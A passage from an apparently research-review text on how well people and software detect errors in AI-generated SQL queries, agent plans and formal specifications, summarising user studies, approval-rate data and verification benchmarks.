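*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses restatements to check automatically whether an SQL query matches the user's request. One language model sees the query and the structure of the database, but not the request, and writes the question that the query would answer. Another model compares this question with the request and scores their agreement from 1 to 5. The system rejects the query if the score is too low.

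The researchers hide the user's request from the model that translates the formal version back into plain language, because a model that knew the request could accidentally correct the original mistake in its translation. The same precaution would make sense for any model-written restatement that a user will read.

Translating a query back into a question can still miss errors. For the Adam query, a model might write "How many authors have Adam in their name?", and the model that compares the questions might treat this as a rewording of the request for authors named Adam. Alrashed and colleagues' methods, which also include running queries on small invented databases, flagged only 64% of the errors made by a strong SQL generator.

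Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, tested a different kind of round trip. They used rules to turn AI-written Python into English steps, gave those steps to the AI as a new request, and compared the new program's results with the original's. The results matched about 85% of the time, both for 126 test requests and for 191 requests from participants in their user study. This shows that the steps usually work as instructions to the AI, but not that a person would read them correctly. Wording that works for the AI can sometimes mislead a person. Python counts list positions from zero, so "the item in position 1" is the second item to Python but the first to most people. Liu and colleagues had to add one to such numbers before showing them to users and subtract one before sending them back to the AI.

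### Noticing a wrong query from its description

Elgohary and colleagues collected unusually direct data on whether people can spot a wrong query from a restatement. They needed people who didn't know SQL to explain what was wrong with AI-written queries, so they showed ten annotators a request, a template-based restatement of the query, and an overview of the database with two rows from each table. The annotators first decided whether the query answered the request, and if they thought it didn't, they wrote a short correction.

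The annotators judged 5,409 examples. In 427 of them, the query was known to be correct, and the annotators accepted 96.4% of these, a false alarm rate of 3.6%. In the other 4,982, the query differed from the benchmark's, and the annotators accepted only 279. The researchers examined those 279 and found that 95.5% were correct but written differently from the benchmark's. That leaves about 13 wrong queries that the annotators accepted. If the queries they rejected in this group were all wrong, the annotators caught more than 99% of the wrong ones.

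This result is far better than any other in the field, partly because of the study's conditions. The researchers checked samples of each annotator's work, dropped people who were inaccurate, and had others redo their examples. Annotators took about six minutes per example. Nearly nine in ten queries were wrong, so annotators had good reason to expect errors, whereas users of a good AI system mostly see correct plans. However, annotators had to write a correction whenever they rejected a query, so a lazy annotator would have accepted too many.

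Many of the errors were also easy to see. The queries came from a 2019 system that got fewer than half of the benchmark's requests right. When asked for races held between 2009 and 2011, it looked for racing circuits with a latitude between 2009 and 2011. About two-thirds of the changes needed to correct the queries involved a single word or symbol. In 89% of those changes, it was the name of a table or column, which a restatement shows.

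The annotators also caught some subtler errors. One request was for types of school that have two schools, but the query looked for types with at least two, and the annotator replied, "You should not use greater than."

In the capture-the-flag experiment, by contrast, translating temporal logic into English made no significant difference. Those players had to work out whether a specification allowed any losing route, while the annotators mostly had to notice that a description mentioned the wrong thing, such as the wrong column name. A restatement makes that kind of error visible, but readers still have to work out a rule's consequences themselves.

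A plain-language restatement can also sound right when the query doesn't fit the data. During a test of SQLucid, its lead developer worked through 100 requests and got 89 right. In one of the failures, a request about French citizens, the developer's query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database recorded it as "France". A description of that query would match the request almost word for word, so someone would have to look at the data to find the error.

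The annotators found it easier to notice an error than to explain how to fix it. In a sample of 200 corrections, 81.5% fully described the change needed, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% just reworded the original request. Most of the incomplete corrections were for queries with large errors.

### Host city or winner?

Liu and colleagues tested restatements with 24 spreadsheet users, most of whom had at least some programming experience. Participants typed requests in English, and Codex turned them into Python code, which participants never saw. Half saw the code's results and a rule-based restatement of the code as steps, which they could edit and resubmit. The other half saw the results and general advice on writing requests, such as breaking a task into steps.

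One task was to find out how many times the city of New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. The table listed both the winning team and the host city of each game. For several participants, the AI wrote

```python
df[df['Host City'] == 'New Orleans']['Winner'].count()
```

This counts the games played in New Orleans, whoever won. The restatement was:

1. select rows where column Host City is New Orleans
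2. select column Winner
3. count

The words "Host City" show that the first step selects the wrong games. One participant recalled, "immediately, I saw that it picked from the 'Host City'". A participant could then replace that step with one that selected games won by the New Orleans Saints, and run the steps again. A freely worded restatement, such as "This counts New Orleans's Super Bowl wins", would have hidden the mistake.

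In another of the researchers' examples, the AI has to calculate the average length of each astronaut's missions. It counts the missions by counting how often "STS", a label for Space Shuttle flights, appears in a list. Astronauts who flew on other spacecraft get an empty cell. Users can tell from the empty cells that something is wrong, and they can find the mistake in the step that mentions "STS".

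These cases are persuasive, but the experiment didn't measure whether restatements help people detect errors. All 24 participants finished all three tasks, including those who saw no restatement. The tables had only about 25 rows, so people could check many results by eye. Participants also decided when they had finished, and the researchers counted a few slightly wrong answers as successes because the person had misread the task.

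| Measure | With restated steps | With general advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | All | All |
| Average total time | 33 min | 28 min |
| Attempts on the Super Bowl task | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Times people built on a partial answer | 19 | 7 |

The two groups revised their requests in significantly different ways. People with restated steps more often recognised that the AI had done part of the job, then moved on to the next part. The groups did not differ significantly in time, number of attempts, or ratings of workload and usability.

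The other benefits were self-reported. Some participants who saw restated steps said it was easier to find errors, and that they better understood what the system could do and trusted its results more. The gain in trust is hard to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and the study did not compare trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

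*An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several aids for correcting AI-written database queries. The 26 participants ranged from people who had never used SQL to experienced users. Each had 45 minutes to correct as many wrong queries as possible, and the software assigned an aid to each query at random.

One aid was a version of *DIY*, which Narechania and colleagues presented in 2021 after an exploratory study with 12 users. It explains a query step by step, runs it on a small sample of the database, and lets users replace wrong names or values through drop-down menus. SQLVis draws a diagram of the query. MISP, the system from *Model-based Interactive Semantic Parsing* (2019), asks the user questions about parts of the query it is unsure of. For comparison, people also corrected queries by editing the SQL themselves.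 An extended account of the experiment by Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, gives these results:

| Aid | Queries corrected | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Editing SQL directly | 55% | 110 s |
| Step explanation (DIY) | 56% | 111 s |
| Diagram (SQLVis) | 60% | 116 s |
| Dialogue (MISP) | 53% | 129 s |

None of the differences was significant (p = 0.82 for accuracy).

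*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a much better result for restatements, and some of the same researchers worked on both studies. SQLucid shows the same kind of steps as STEPS. Pointing to a table or column in a step highlights the matching data, and clicking on a step shows the result up to that point. Users correct a query by rewriting, adding or deleting steps. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks about the first quarter of 2022, but a step keeps only the records from January. The user changes "January" to "between January and March" and adds a step for the missing year. The system then changes only those parts of the query.

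Thirty people used SQLucid, DIY and MISP for ten minutes each, with eight tasks per tool. An earlier experiment with 24 people compared STEPS with DIY and MISP. The table shows the share of completed tasks that were correct.

| Experiment | Editable steps | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS, 24 people | 86% | 68% | 57% |
| SQLucid, 30 people | 85% | 67% | 56% |

People also finished more tasks with SQLucid, 6.6 out of 8 compared with 5.4 for DIY and 3.0 for MISP.

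The percentages in the two studies measure different things. Ning and colleagues used only queries that AI models had got wrong and told participants to correct them, so nobody had to decide whether a query contained an error. The study therefore measured repair, and a participant who found the error but couldn't fix it scored the same as one who never found it. In the SQLucid experiment, the first query was already right for about half of the tasks, and participants could score a point by leaving it unchanged.

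A rough calculation puts the studies on the same scale. If a share $s$ of the first queries was right, a share $a$ of the final ones was right, and nobody spoiled a correct query, then the share of wrong queries that people repaired was

$$\frac{a-s}{1-s}.$$

With $s = 0.48$ and $a = 0.85$, people using SQLucid repaired about 71% of the wrong queries. The same calculation gives about 37% for DIY and 10% for MISP. These figures are probably too high, because the tasks people left unfinished were presumably the harder ones. Still, SQLucid's 71% is fairly close to the 53–60% in the study by Ning and colleagues. The puzzling figure is now DIY's 37%, which is well below its 56% in that study.

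The results probably differ because Ning's participants could edit the SQL by hand when DIY's menus offered no suitable correction, while participants in the STEPS experiment could see the SQL but not edit it. About two-thirds of Ning's participants knew some SQL. The SQLucid paper also attributes much of the poor performance of DIY and MISP to the limited ways of making corrections, and half of its participants had never used SQL. Neither the STEPS nor the SQLucid experiment included direct SQL editing as a comparison, so neither contradicts the finding that DIY was no better than editing.

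Participants' comments fit this explanation. Most of Ning's participants found the step explanations useful for identifying errors, but about half found the explanations useless for repairing them. Users could replace a name or value through the menus but couldn't add or remove a clause, and the menus gave little help in checking whether a correction had worked. Letting users edit the steps removes much of that difficulty.

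The null result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers counted a query as direct editing whenever someone ignored the aid on offer. Experienced SQL users ignored the step explanation about half the time, and novices only about one time in seven. The direct-editing score therefore overrepresents the people who knew SQL best, which could hide a benefit of the aids for everyone else. The study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 140 queries per aid, the difference between two aids has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, and more after accounting for each person correcting several queries.

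The benchmark also adds some uncertainty. Both experiments used requests from Spider, and Ning and colleagues counted a query as wrong if its results differed from those of Spider's query. Alrashed and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the apparent failures of a current SQL generator came from faulty benchmark answers. The older models in Ning's study made many more real mistakes, but some participants may still have received a query that needed no correction.

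### Which part of SQLucid helped?

SQLucid combines a restatement, free editing, highlighted data and intermediate results. Its developers ran a smaller study to find out what the last two features contribute. Eight people used four versions of the tool.

| Version | Tasks completed (of 8) | Completed tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Editable steps only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| Steps and highlighting | 5.5 | 83.1% |
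| Steps and intermediate results | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| All features | 6.4 | 84.3% |

The extra features helped people finish more tasks but barely changed how often they were right. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, which is hard to believe because the averages span less than three points, while individual scores had standard deviations of 8 to 16 points. In the STEPS experiment, users got 86% of their completed tasks right without highlighting or intermediate results, which also suggests that the extra features add little accuracy.

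Editable steps therefore seem to account for most of the advantage over DIY and MISP. The study can't separate the effect of reading the steps from that of editing them, because every version allowed both. Reading must have played some part, since people have to notice an error before they can correct it. A test with a simulated user suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in noticing errors. When the simulated user spotted every wrong step and knew how to correct it, STEPS produced the right query for 98% of the benchmark's requests. Real people did less well, though they also had a time limit and different tasks.

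SQLucid's users seem to have rejected few correct queries. In the main experiment, the first query was correct in 48% of tasks, and the paper reports that people left the steps unedited in those cases. If the rough estimate above is right, they repaired 70% of the wrong queries, so they noticed at least that many. That would be a good result, but participants knew they were testing tools for correcting mistakes and probably read the steps more carefully than they would at work.

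### More confident, but not more often right

In the eight-person study, highlighting and intermediate results significantly raised people's confidence in their final queries but hardly changed their accuracy. One participant said that intermediate results "give me confidence about the final outcome". A feature that makes people surer of every answer without improving accuracy also makes them surer of the wrong ones. Similarly, DIY's users in the larger experiment rated their confidence at 5.3 out of 7 on average, though a third of the queries they submitted were wrong.

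Ipeirotis and Zheng's study suggests that an accurate description isn't enough to prevent this. All 20 participants knew SQL, so they could read a query as a complete and exact description of what it does. Ten used a commercial GPT-4o-based tool that showed its SQL and let them edit it, and the other ten wrote queries by hand. Both groups had the same 12 tasks, with hints naming the columns and operations to use.

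People with the AI tool took 31% less time per query, but 46% of their answers were right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. This difference may be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it narrows to 50% versus 64% if one person whose tool kept timing out is excluded. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, which would make fewer of these mistakes.

In the AI group, 34 of the 65 wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result, as did 26 of the 43 wrong answers from people who wrote their own SQL. In the 11 sessions with usable recordings, people's positive remarks while working did not reliably predict whether their answer was right. Haste doesn't seem to explain the errors, because people in both groups spent longer on the answers they got wrong.

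Ipeirotis and Zheng conclude from earlier work, including the studies of DIY and SQLucid, that showing people how a query works helps only if it lets them check for the error. The Adam query is a good test of this because the four people who submitted it could see `'%Adam%'` on the screen and knew what percent signs do in SQL. The count of 39 gave them no reason to suspect a mistake, but a list of the 39 names would have shown them that the query also matched Abigail Adams.

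## Do people catch mistakes when they approve an AI agent's plan?

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching websites, editing files or making payments. Its plan is usually in ordinary language, so the user doesn't need it restated. But the agent still has to turn each step into actions, and a step that reads well can lead to the wrong action.

### How agents ask for approval

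Some agents show a list of steps before they start. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, uses a language model to direct several agents, including one that browses the web and one that writes code. *Magentic-UI* (2025) gives the example of a request for a file listing the latest papers on "computer-use". The system proposes roughly these steps:

1. The browsing agent searches for papers with the keywords "computer-use" and collects their details.
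2. The coding agent creates a file with each paper's title, authors, date, abstract and link.

The user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or accept the current one, and work starts only after they accept. The plan leaves open how recent a paper must be to count as one of the "latest". A user who cares about this can specify it if they notice that it is missing.

Magentic-UI also asks for permission while it works. Its developers labelled each type of action by whether it can be undone. The system always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

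Other tools, such as GitHub Spec Kit, organise AI coding around a requirements document written in ordinary language. Lahiri says that this improves traceability, but that the requirements remain informal and a machine can't check them. A requirement such as "the function removes duplicates" would still have both meanings it had in the original request.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets the agent work longer without asking, the default on several subscription plans. A permission request usually covers a single action, so a user could approve fifty sensible edits to a program that does the wrong thing overall.

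### When a wrong plan looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan approval with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5 handled six everyday requests in a simulation. About half the participants could edit its plans, while the rest had to accept them. Within each half, some could check and correct every action as the agent worked, and the others had to let it run. The four resulting groups had 60 to 64 people each. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result.

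Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers had rated three of the original plans as correct and three as flawed. The table shows the answers of the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, and how often the agent succeeded when nobody intervened.

| Request | Researchers' rating | People who trusted the plan | Correct results without intervention |
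|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. By the researchers' ratings, the detection and false alarm rates were therefore both about 13%, so $d'$ was zero.

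The last column shows why those ratings are an imperfect standard. Participants had to predict the outcome, and a flawed plan sometimes led to a good outcome. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, but the agent usually made the payment correctly. The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Someone who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the Japan plan would have predicted both outcomes well, but the study would have counted both answers as wrong.

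The currency exchange is a clearer case. The request was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. In outline, the plan was:

- 1\. Log in to the account
- 2\. Conduct foreign exchange transactions
  - 2.1 Buy euros
  - 2.2 Sell US dollars

This agent could take only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this limit, and people who could edit the plan were supposed to split step 2 in two. But the plan seems to match the request because it lists both transactions. As with the temporal-logic formulas, people seem to have read the plan as a sensible author would have meant it, rather than as the system would carry it out.

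He et al. suggest that the plans misled people because they were well structured and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the currency plan's success rate only from zero to between 10% and 13%, and lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. The alarm plan's success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. If people can't tell which plans are flawed, they will edit good plans as well as bad ones, and a mistaken edit does more harm to a good plan.

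Letting participants see and replace individual actions raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from 3–6% to 22–23%, but more than three-quarters of these trips still went wrong. Across all six requests, each group's average success rate was between 47% and 56%, with no significant differences between groups. More involved participants reported a higher workload and less confidence, but they were no better at judging which plans to trust.

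Participants were also checking plans for requests that the researchers had chosen. In the flight request, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday, then asks for flights to Amsterdam and back tomorrow. The researchers rated a plan to book tomorrow's flights as correct because it followed the request. A real traveller might have given the wrong day and would want the agent to ask, but participants couldn't know whether the day was a mistake.

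GPT-3.5 is also much less capable than current models, and a current agent would probably make both currency exchanges. The experiment is better evidence that people approve plausible plans without noticing their faults than it is of how often today's plans have faults.

### Splitting an analysis into assumptions and steps

A plan can also list the assumptions behind it. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two tools that do this and compares them with a chat interface. The 18 participants regularly analysed data in Python.

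| Version | How the user checks and corrects the analysis |
|---|---|
| Chat | Reads a fixed list of assumptions and the finished code, then sends follow-up requests |
| Stepwise | Edits the assumptions and code for one step before moving on to the next |
| Phasewise | Edits the assumptions for the whole task, then the plan, then the code |

The researchers chose and altered the tasks so that the AI got every one wrong without help. In one task, the user wanted Nivea's five highest-rated products, but the AI failed to recognise several Nivea sub-brands in the data. If a tool states which brand names it assumes count as Nivea, the user can object before any code runs.

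Each person did two tasks with each version and told the researcher when they thought the answer was right. In 31 of the 108 tasks, they said so when the answer still contained an error. This happened 13 times with chat, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise.

The difference was not significant (p = 0.61), but 18 people are too few to rule out a real drop from 13 to 8 out of 36 tasks, which would be useful. Participants reported significantly more control with both editable versions and found verification easier. One said that with the chat version's fixed assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

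The participants knew their job was to find the AI's mistakes. Every initial answer was wrong, so the study also can't show whether editable assumptions lead people to reject correct analyses.

If someone changed an early step, the tool regenerated all the later steps and discarded any corrections to them. One participant was surprised that an edit had disappeared, and others avoided changing early steps because they would have to check everything again. A user who has already approved a correction may not think to check that it is still there.

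### Feeling in control and finding errors

*Cocoa* (2024) describes a tool that lets researchers plan a project with an agent inside a document. The agent suggests steps, and the user can edit them, run them one at a time or do some themselves. In a study, 16 participants found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat interface, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3. They did not rate it significantly higher for ease of use or usefulness.

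Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, but this doesn't measure how many errors they caught, because people also edit plans that contain no error. One participant, for example, changed a search to cover the publications they preferred. Participants spent 34% of the session inspecting output, compared with 54% for chat. They may have found the output easier to check, or checked it less.

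Magentic-UI shows how far people's opinions of a tool can differ from their results with it. Twelve people used it for an hour and gave it a usability score of about 75 out of 100. Many valued being able to edit plans, mostly to add their own preferences. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same sessions, since the tasks and many of the participants' remarks match, but it also includes a count of the errors.

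One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

Even a careful reader of the original plan could not have caught that error, because the agent decided to estimate the price only after the search failed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. Ticket prices also varied by day. Of the three people who noticed this, one wanted the average price, one the highest, and one the weekend price. They had to decide part of what they wanted after the work had begun.

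Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried to make such decisions easier to see. In an early test of three displays, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, so the researchers designed a new display around the result. It listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick, a question mark or a cross beside each requirement. Each item linked to the relevant screenshots and records of the agent's actions.

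Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with Magentic-UI's usual display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the usual display and 77% with the new one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. Working back from the published averages gives the number of errors of each kind:

| Measure | Usual display | New display |
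|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The detection rate was 54% with either display, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. People recognised wrong answers faster with the new display, but they were more confident when they missed one. The ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers added them by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick.

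A larger improvement reported for Magentic-UI comes from a test without people. The system solved 30% of a set of general research questions alone and 52% with help from a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for solving each question. In 18% of the tasks, the simulated user also had to supply the final answer. The test shows that an agent benefits from good help, but it didn't measure whether people would notice when the agent needs help.

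### What approval rates can show

Data from everyday use avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment but rarely record which requests were wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Anthropic published this figure to support a product change, and acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine.

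A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. Let $w$ be the share of requests that are wrong, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. If users reject 3% of requests, then

$$wD + (1-w)F = 0.03.$$

Very different reviewers can produce this result:

| Requests that are wrong | Wrong requests rejected | Correct requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 2% |
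| 3% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 3% |

The reviewer in the second row makes no mistakes, while the one in the last row does no better than rejecting requests at random. The equation still limits $D$ to at most $0.03/w$, so if one request in ten were wrong, users would be catching at most 30% of the wrong ones. To find out how well users actually do, someone would have to judge a sample of the requests independently.

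Approvals can also hide partial objections. Several people who tested Magentic-UI wanted to suggest an alternative when the system asked for permission, but they could only accept or reject the action. The data therefore don't distinguish users who were fully satisfied from those who approved a request because it was close enough. Rejections are ambiguous too, since a user may have changed their mind.

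Anthropic has also studied how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. The Decoder reports that new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the share is over 40% after about 750 sessions, and that interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may be switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong.

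People who interrupt an agent more often don't necessarily notice more errors. Someone who approves everything automatically can object only by interrupting, while a new user can reject a request. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which republishes Anthropic's study, notes that some users may also be changing the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product.

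These figures concern actions during the work. They do not show how often people edit or reject a plan before it starts.

### Asking about goals before planning

Some mismatches are already in the request, so an agent could ask about them before it makes a plan. Participants who tested Magentic-UI liked its clarifying questions and wanted more of them. One said that an agent looking for restaurants should ask about the budget and whether the user was vegan. Two preferred to get all the questions at once rather than be interrupted repeatedly.

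Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay their rent. The person expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from their current account and leaves them overdrawn. The stated goal was only to pay the rent, while the person's full goal included when and how to pay. Sikes and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions would achieve it without achieving everything the person wanted.

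They tested whether language models could discover such hidden goals in standard planning puzzles. Each model received some of the person's goals and the plan the person expected, which was based on mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. The model had to list all the goals. None of the models asked a question unless told to. In a second test, the models asked questions first, and another language model that knew the true goals answered in place of a person.

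The table shows how often two of the models listed exactly the right goals before and after asking questions:

| Type of puzzle | Gemma, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% → 42% | 19% → 27% |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 20% → 18% | 24% → 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% → 32% | 39% → 31% |
| Operating planetary rovers | 22% → 21% | 52% → 37% |
| Operating satellites | 4% → 8% | 12% → 11% |

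Asking questions helped a great deal with the blocks, but made little difference or did harm in most other cases. After asking questions, both models were more likely to add goals that the person didn't have. The share of answers with such goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. An agent that acted on those extra goals would create new mismatches while trying to prevent others. Both models are fairly small, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones.

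The simulated person also sometimes listed all the goals outright, which left the model with little to work out, and at other times gave false or confused information. Real people may answer more sensibly, but they don't have a complete list of their goals to consult. Someone planning four visits to the aquarium may not know whether to use weekday or weekend prices until they learn that the prices differ. An agent could ask only after looking up the prices, and the user may have approved the plan by then.

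## How much of the checking can software do for the user?

Software can test a specification before anyone has written the program it describes. It needs a few examples that pair an input with the right output. Let $T$ be the set of these examples and, as before, let $S$ be the set of input-output pairs that the specification permits. The specification is sound on the examples if it accepts all of them ($T \subseteq S$). To estimate completeness, the software alters the outputs to get a set $M$ of presumably wrong pairs, and calculates the share that the specification rejects:

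$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|M \setminus S|}{|M|}.$$

Lahiri applies this to a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for finding the elements that two lists share. In slightly simplified form, it is

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in common ==> (x in a && x in b)
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |common| ==> common[i] != common[j]
```

The first line requires every element of the output to be in both lists, and the second forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". Suppose the lists are [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], which share 4 and 5. The table shows how the specification treats the correct output and five altered ones, and what happens if `==>` in the first line becomes `<==>`.

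| Output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5] (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| [6] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,5,6] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4,5,9] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [5] | Accepts | Rejects |
| Completeness | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1 |

Both versions are sound on this example. The one-way arrow means that if a number is in the output, it must be in both lists. It doesn't require every shared number to be in the output, so the specification also accepts an empty list as output. The two-way arrow adds that requirement. Lahiri's software gave the original specification the same score of 0.6.

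To run such a check, the software replaces the method's body with a line that assigns an output, such as [4]. It then runs the Dafny verifier to see whether the two conditions hold.

The score depends heavily on which alterations are used. The one-way version would have scored 1 if every altered output had contained an extra number, and 0 if every one had lacked a number. Lahiri therefore wants alterations that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems make. Some altered outputs are still acceptable, such as [5,4] here, and a specification shouldn't lose points for permitting them.

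The examples also have to reflect what the user wants. For [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], the two-way version permits [2] but not [2,2]. That is correct if the user wants each shared number once, but not if they want both copies. The specification gets a perfect score either way because the lists in the table contain no repeats.

### What the scores found

Lahiri compared the scores with expert labels for 64 specifications of small programming problems. Specifications labelled strong mostly scored above 0.66, and those labelled weak scored below it. Three of the specifications labelled strong were too weak. One was meant to describe the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the output be at least that large. For the list [1,5], where the answer is 4, it would accept 100.

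These scores can be wrong by chance. The software altered whole numbers by adding or subtracting a random number up to 10. The largest-difference specification rejects outputs that are too small and accepts those that are too large, so it should score about 0.5. But with three examples and five alterations of each, it would score above 0.66 more than 10% of the time.

Three other specifications labelled strong failed the soundness check because the examples contained miscopied expected outputs, such as 25 for the cube of 5. The check can reveal a conflict between a specification and an example, but a person has to decide which is wrong.

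Lahiri's software could check only 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. Some of the others were in formats it couldn't read, and some were too hard for the verifier. To confirm that a number is not prime, for example, the verifier has to find a smaller number other than 1 that divides it, and it may fail even when one exists.

A test exposes a faulty condition only if it covers the right case. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, includes a model-written precondition that requires a number k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list. It should also have allowed k to equal that number. A test in which the two were equal exposed the error, which no test with a smaller k could have done.

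### Postconditions that catch bugs

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) measured completeness with wrong programs instead of altered outputs. They had a language model write many solutions to each problem and kept the ones that failed a test. A postcondition's score was the share of these programs that it rejected. These programs are closer to natural mistakes than altered outputs are, because a model wrote them while trying to solve the problem. In the best setting, GPT-4 wrote a correct postcondition for 96% of the problems, and correct postconditions rejected up to 81% of the wrong programs on average.

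Asking a model to specify only part of a task sometimes gave better results. One problem was to replace the spaces in a text with underscores, or with a dash where there were more than two spaces in a row. GPT-4's attempt to specify all of this was wrong. When asked for a condition that covered only one aspect, it wrote that the output must contain no spaces. This condition is correct, but an empty output also satisfies it.

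Endres and colleagues also tested postconditions on real bugs from large Java projects. One method was supposed to reverse the direction of a line, but it kept only about ten digits of precision. GPT-4 used a one-line comment to write a postcondition requiring the new direction to be the exact opposite of the old one, which exposed the bug. The postconditions caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight according to Lahiri. Some of these had been missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from data recorded while a program runs.

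The one-in-eight and 81% figures aren't directly comparable. The 81% covers only postconditions already known to be correct, and the programming problems come with fuller descriptions than most code in a large project.

The researchers could also use the repaired version of each Java method to confirm that a postcondition accepted correct code. A developer looking for an unknown bug has no repaired version, so a failed postcondition could mean that either the code or the postcondition is wrong. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study recognised only about half of the incorrect postconditions they saw.

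### Checking that there is something to prove

A simpler check is whether a verified program has a postcondition at all. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) ran this check on Dafny programs written by Claude Opus 4.7, using another team's method. They also checked whether any postcondition referred to a rule in the separate specification file.

| Benchmark | Programs the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with a postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition used the specification |
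|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no stated result to prove, though the verifier had still shown other things, such as that the programs finish. This was caused by the method rather than a failure by the model, because the method's instructions included an example program that listed expected outputs for the verifier to assume, with no postcondition to prove.

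The check takes less than a hundredth of a second per program, but it covers only form. It rejects a good postcondition that doesn't mention the specification file and accepts one that refers to a useless rule. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a rule, `MaxCorrect`, which requires only that the value returned as a list's maximum be non-negative. A program that returns 0 for [5,3,7] satisfies it.

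Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't use the specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs in one Rust benchmark and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. The most likely explanation is that their specifications did not capture the task, although faulty tests or a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust could also cause failures. Hidden tests cover only some inputs, so the true share of wrong programs may be higher.

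### Comparing several versions

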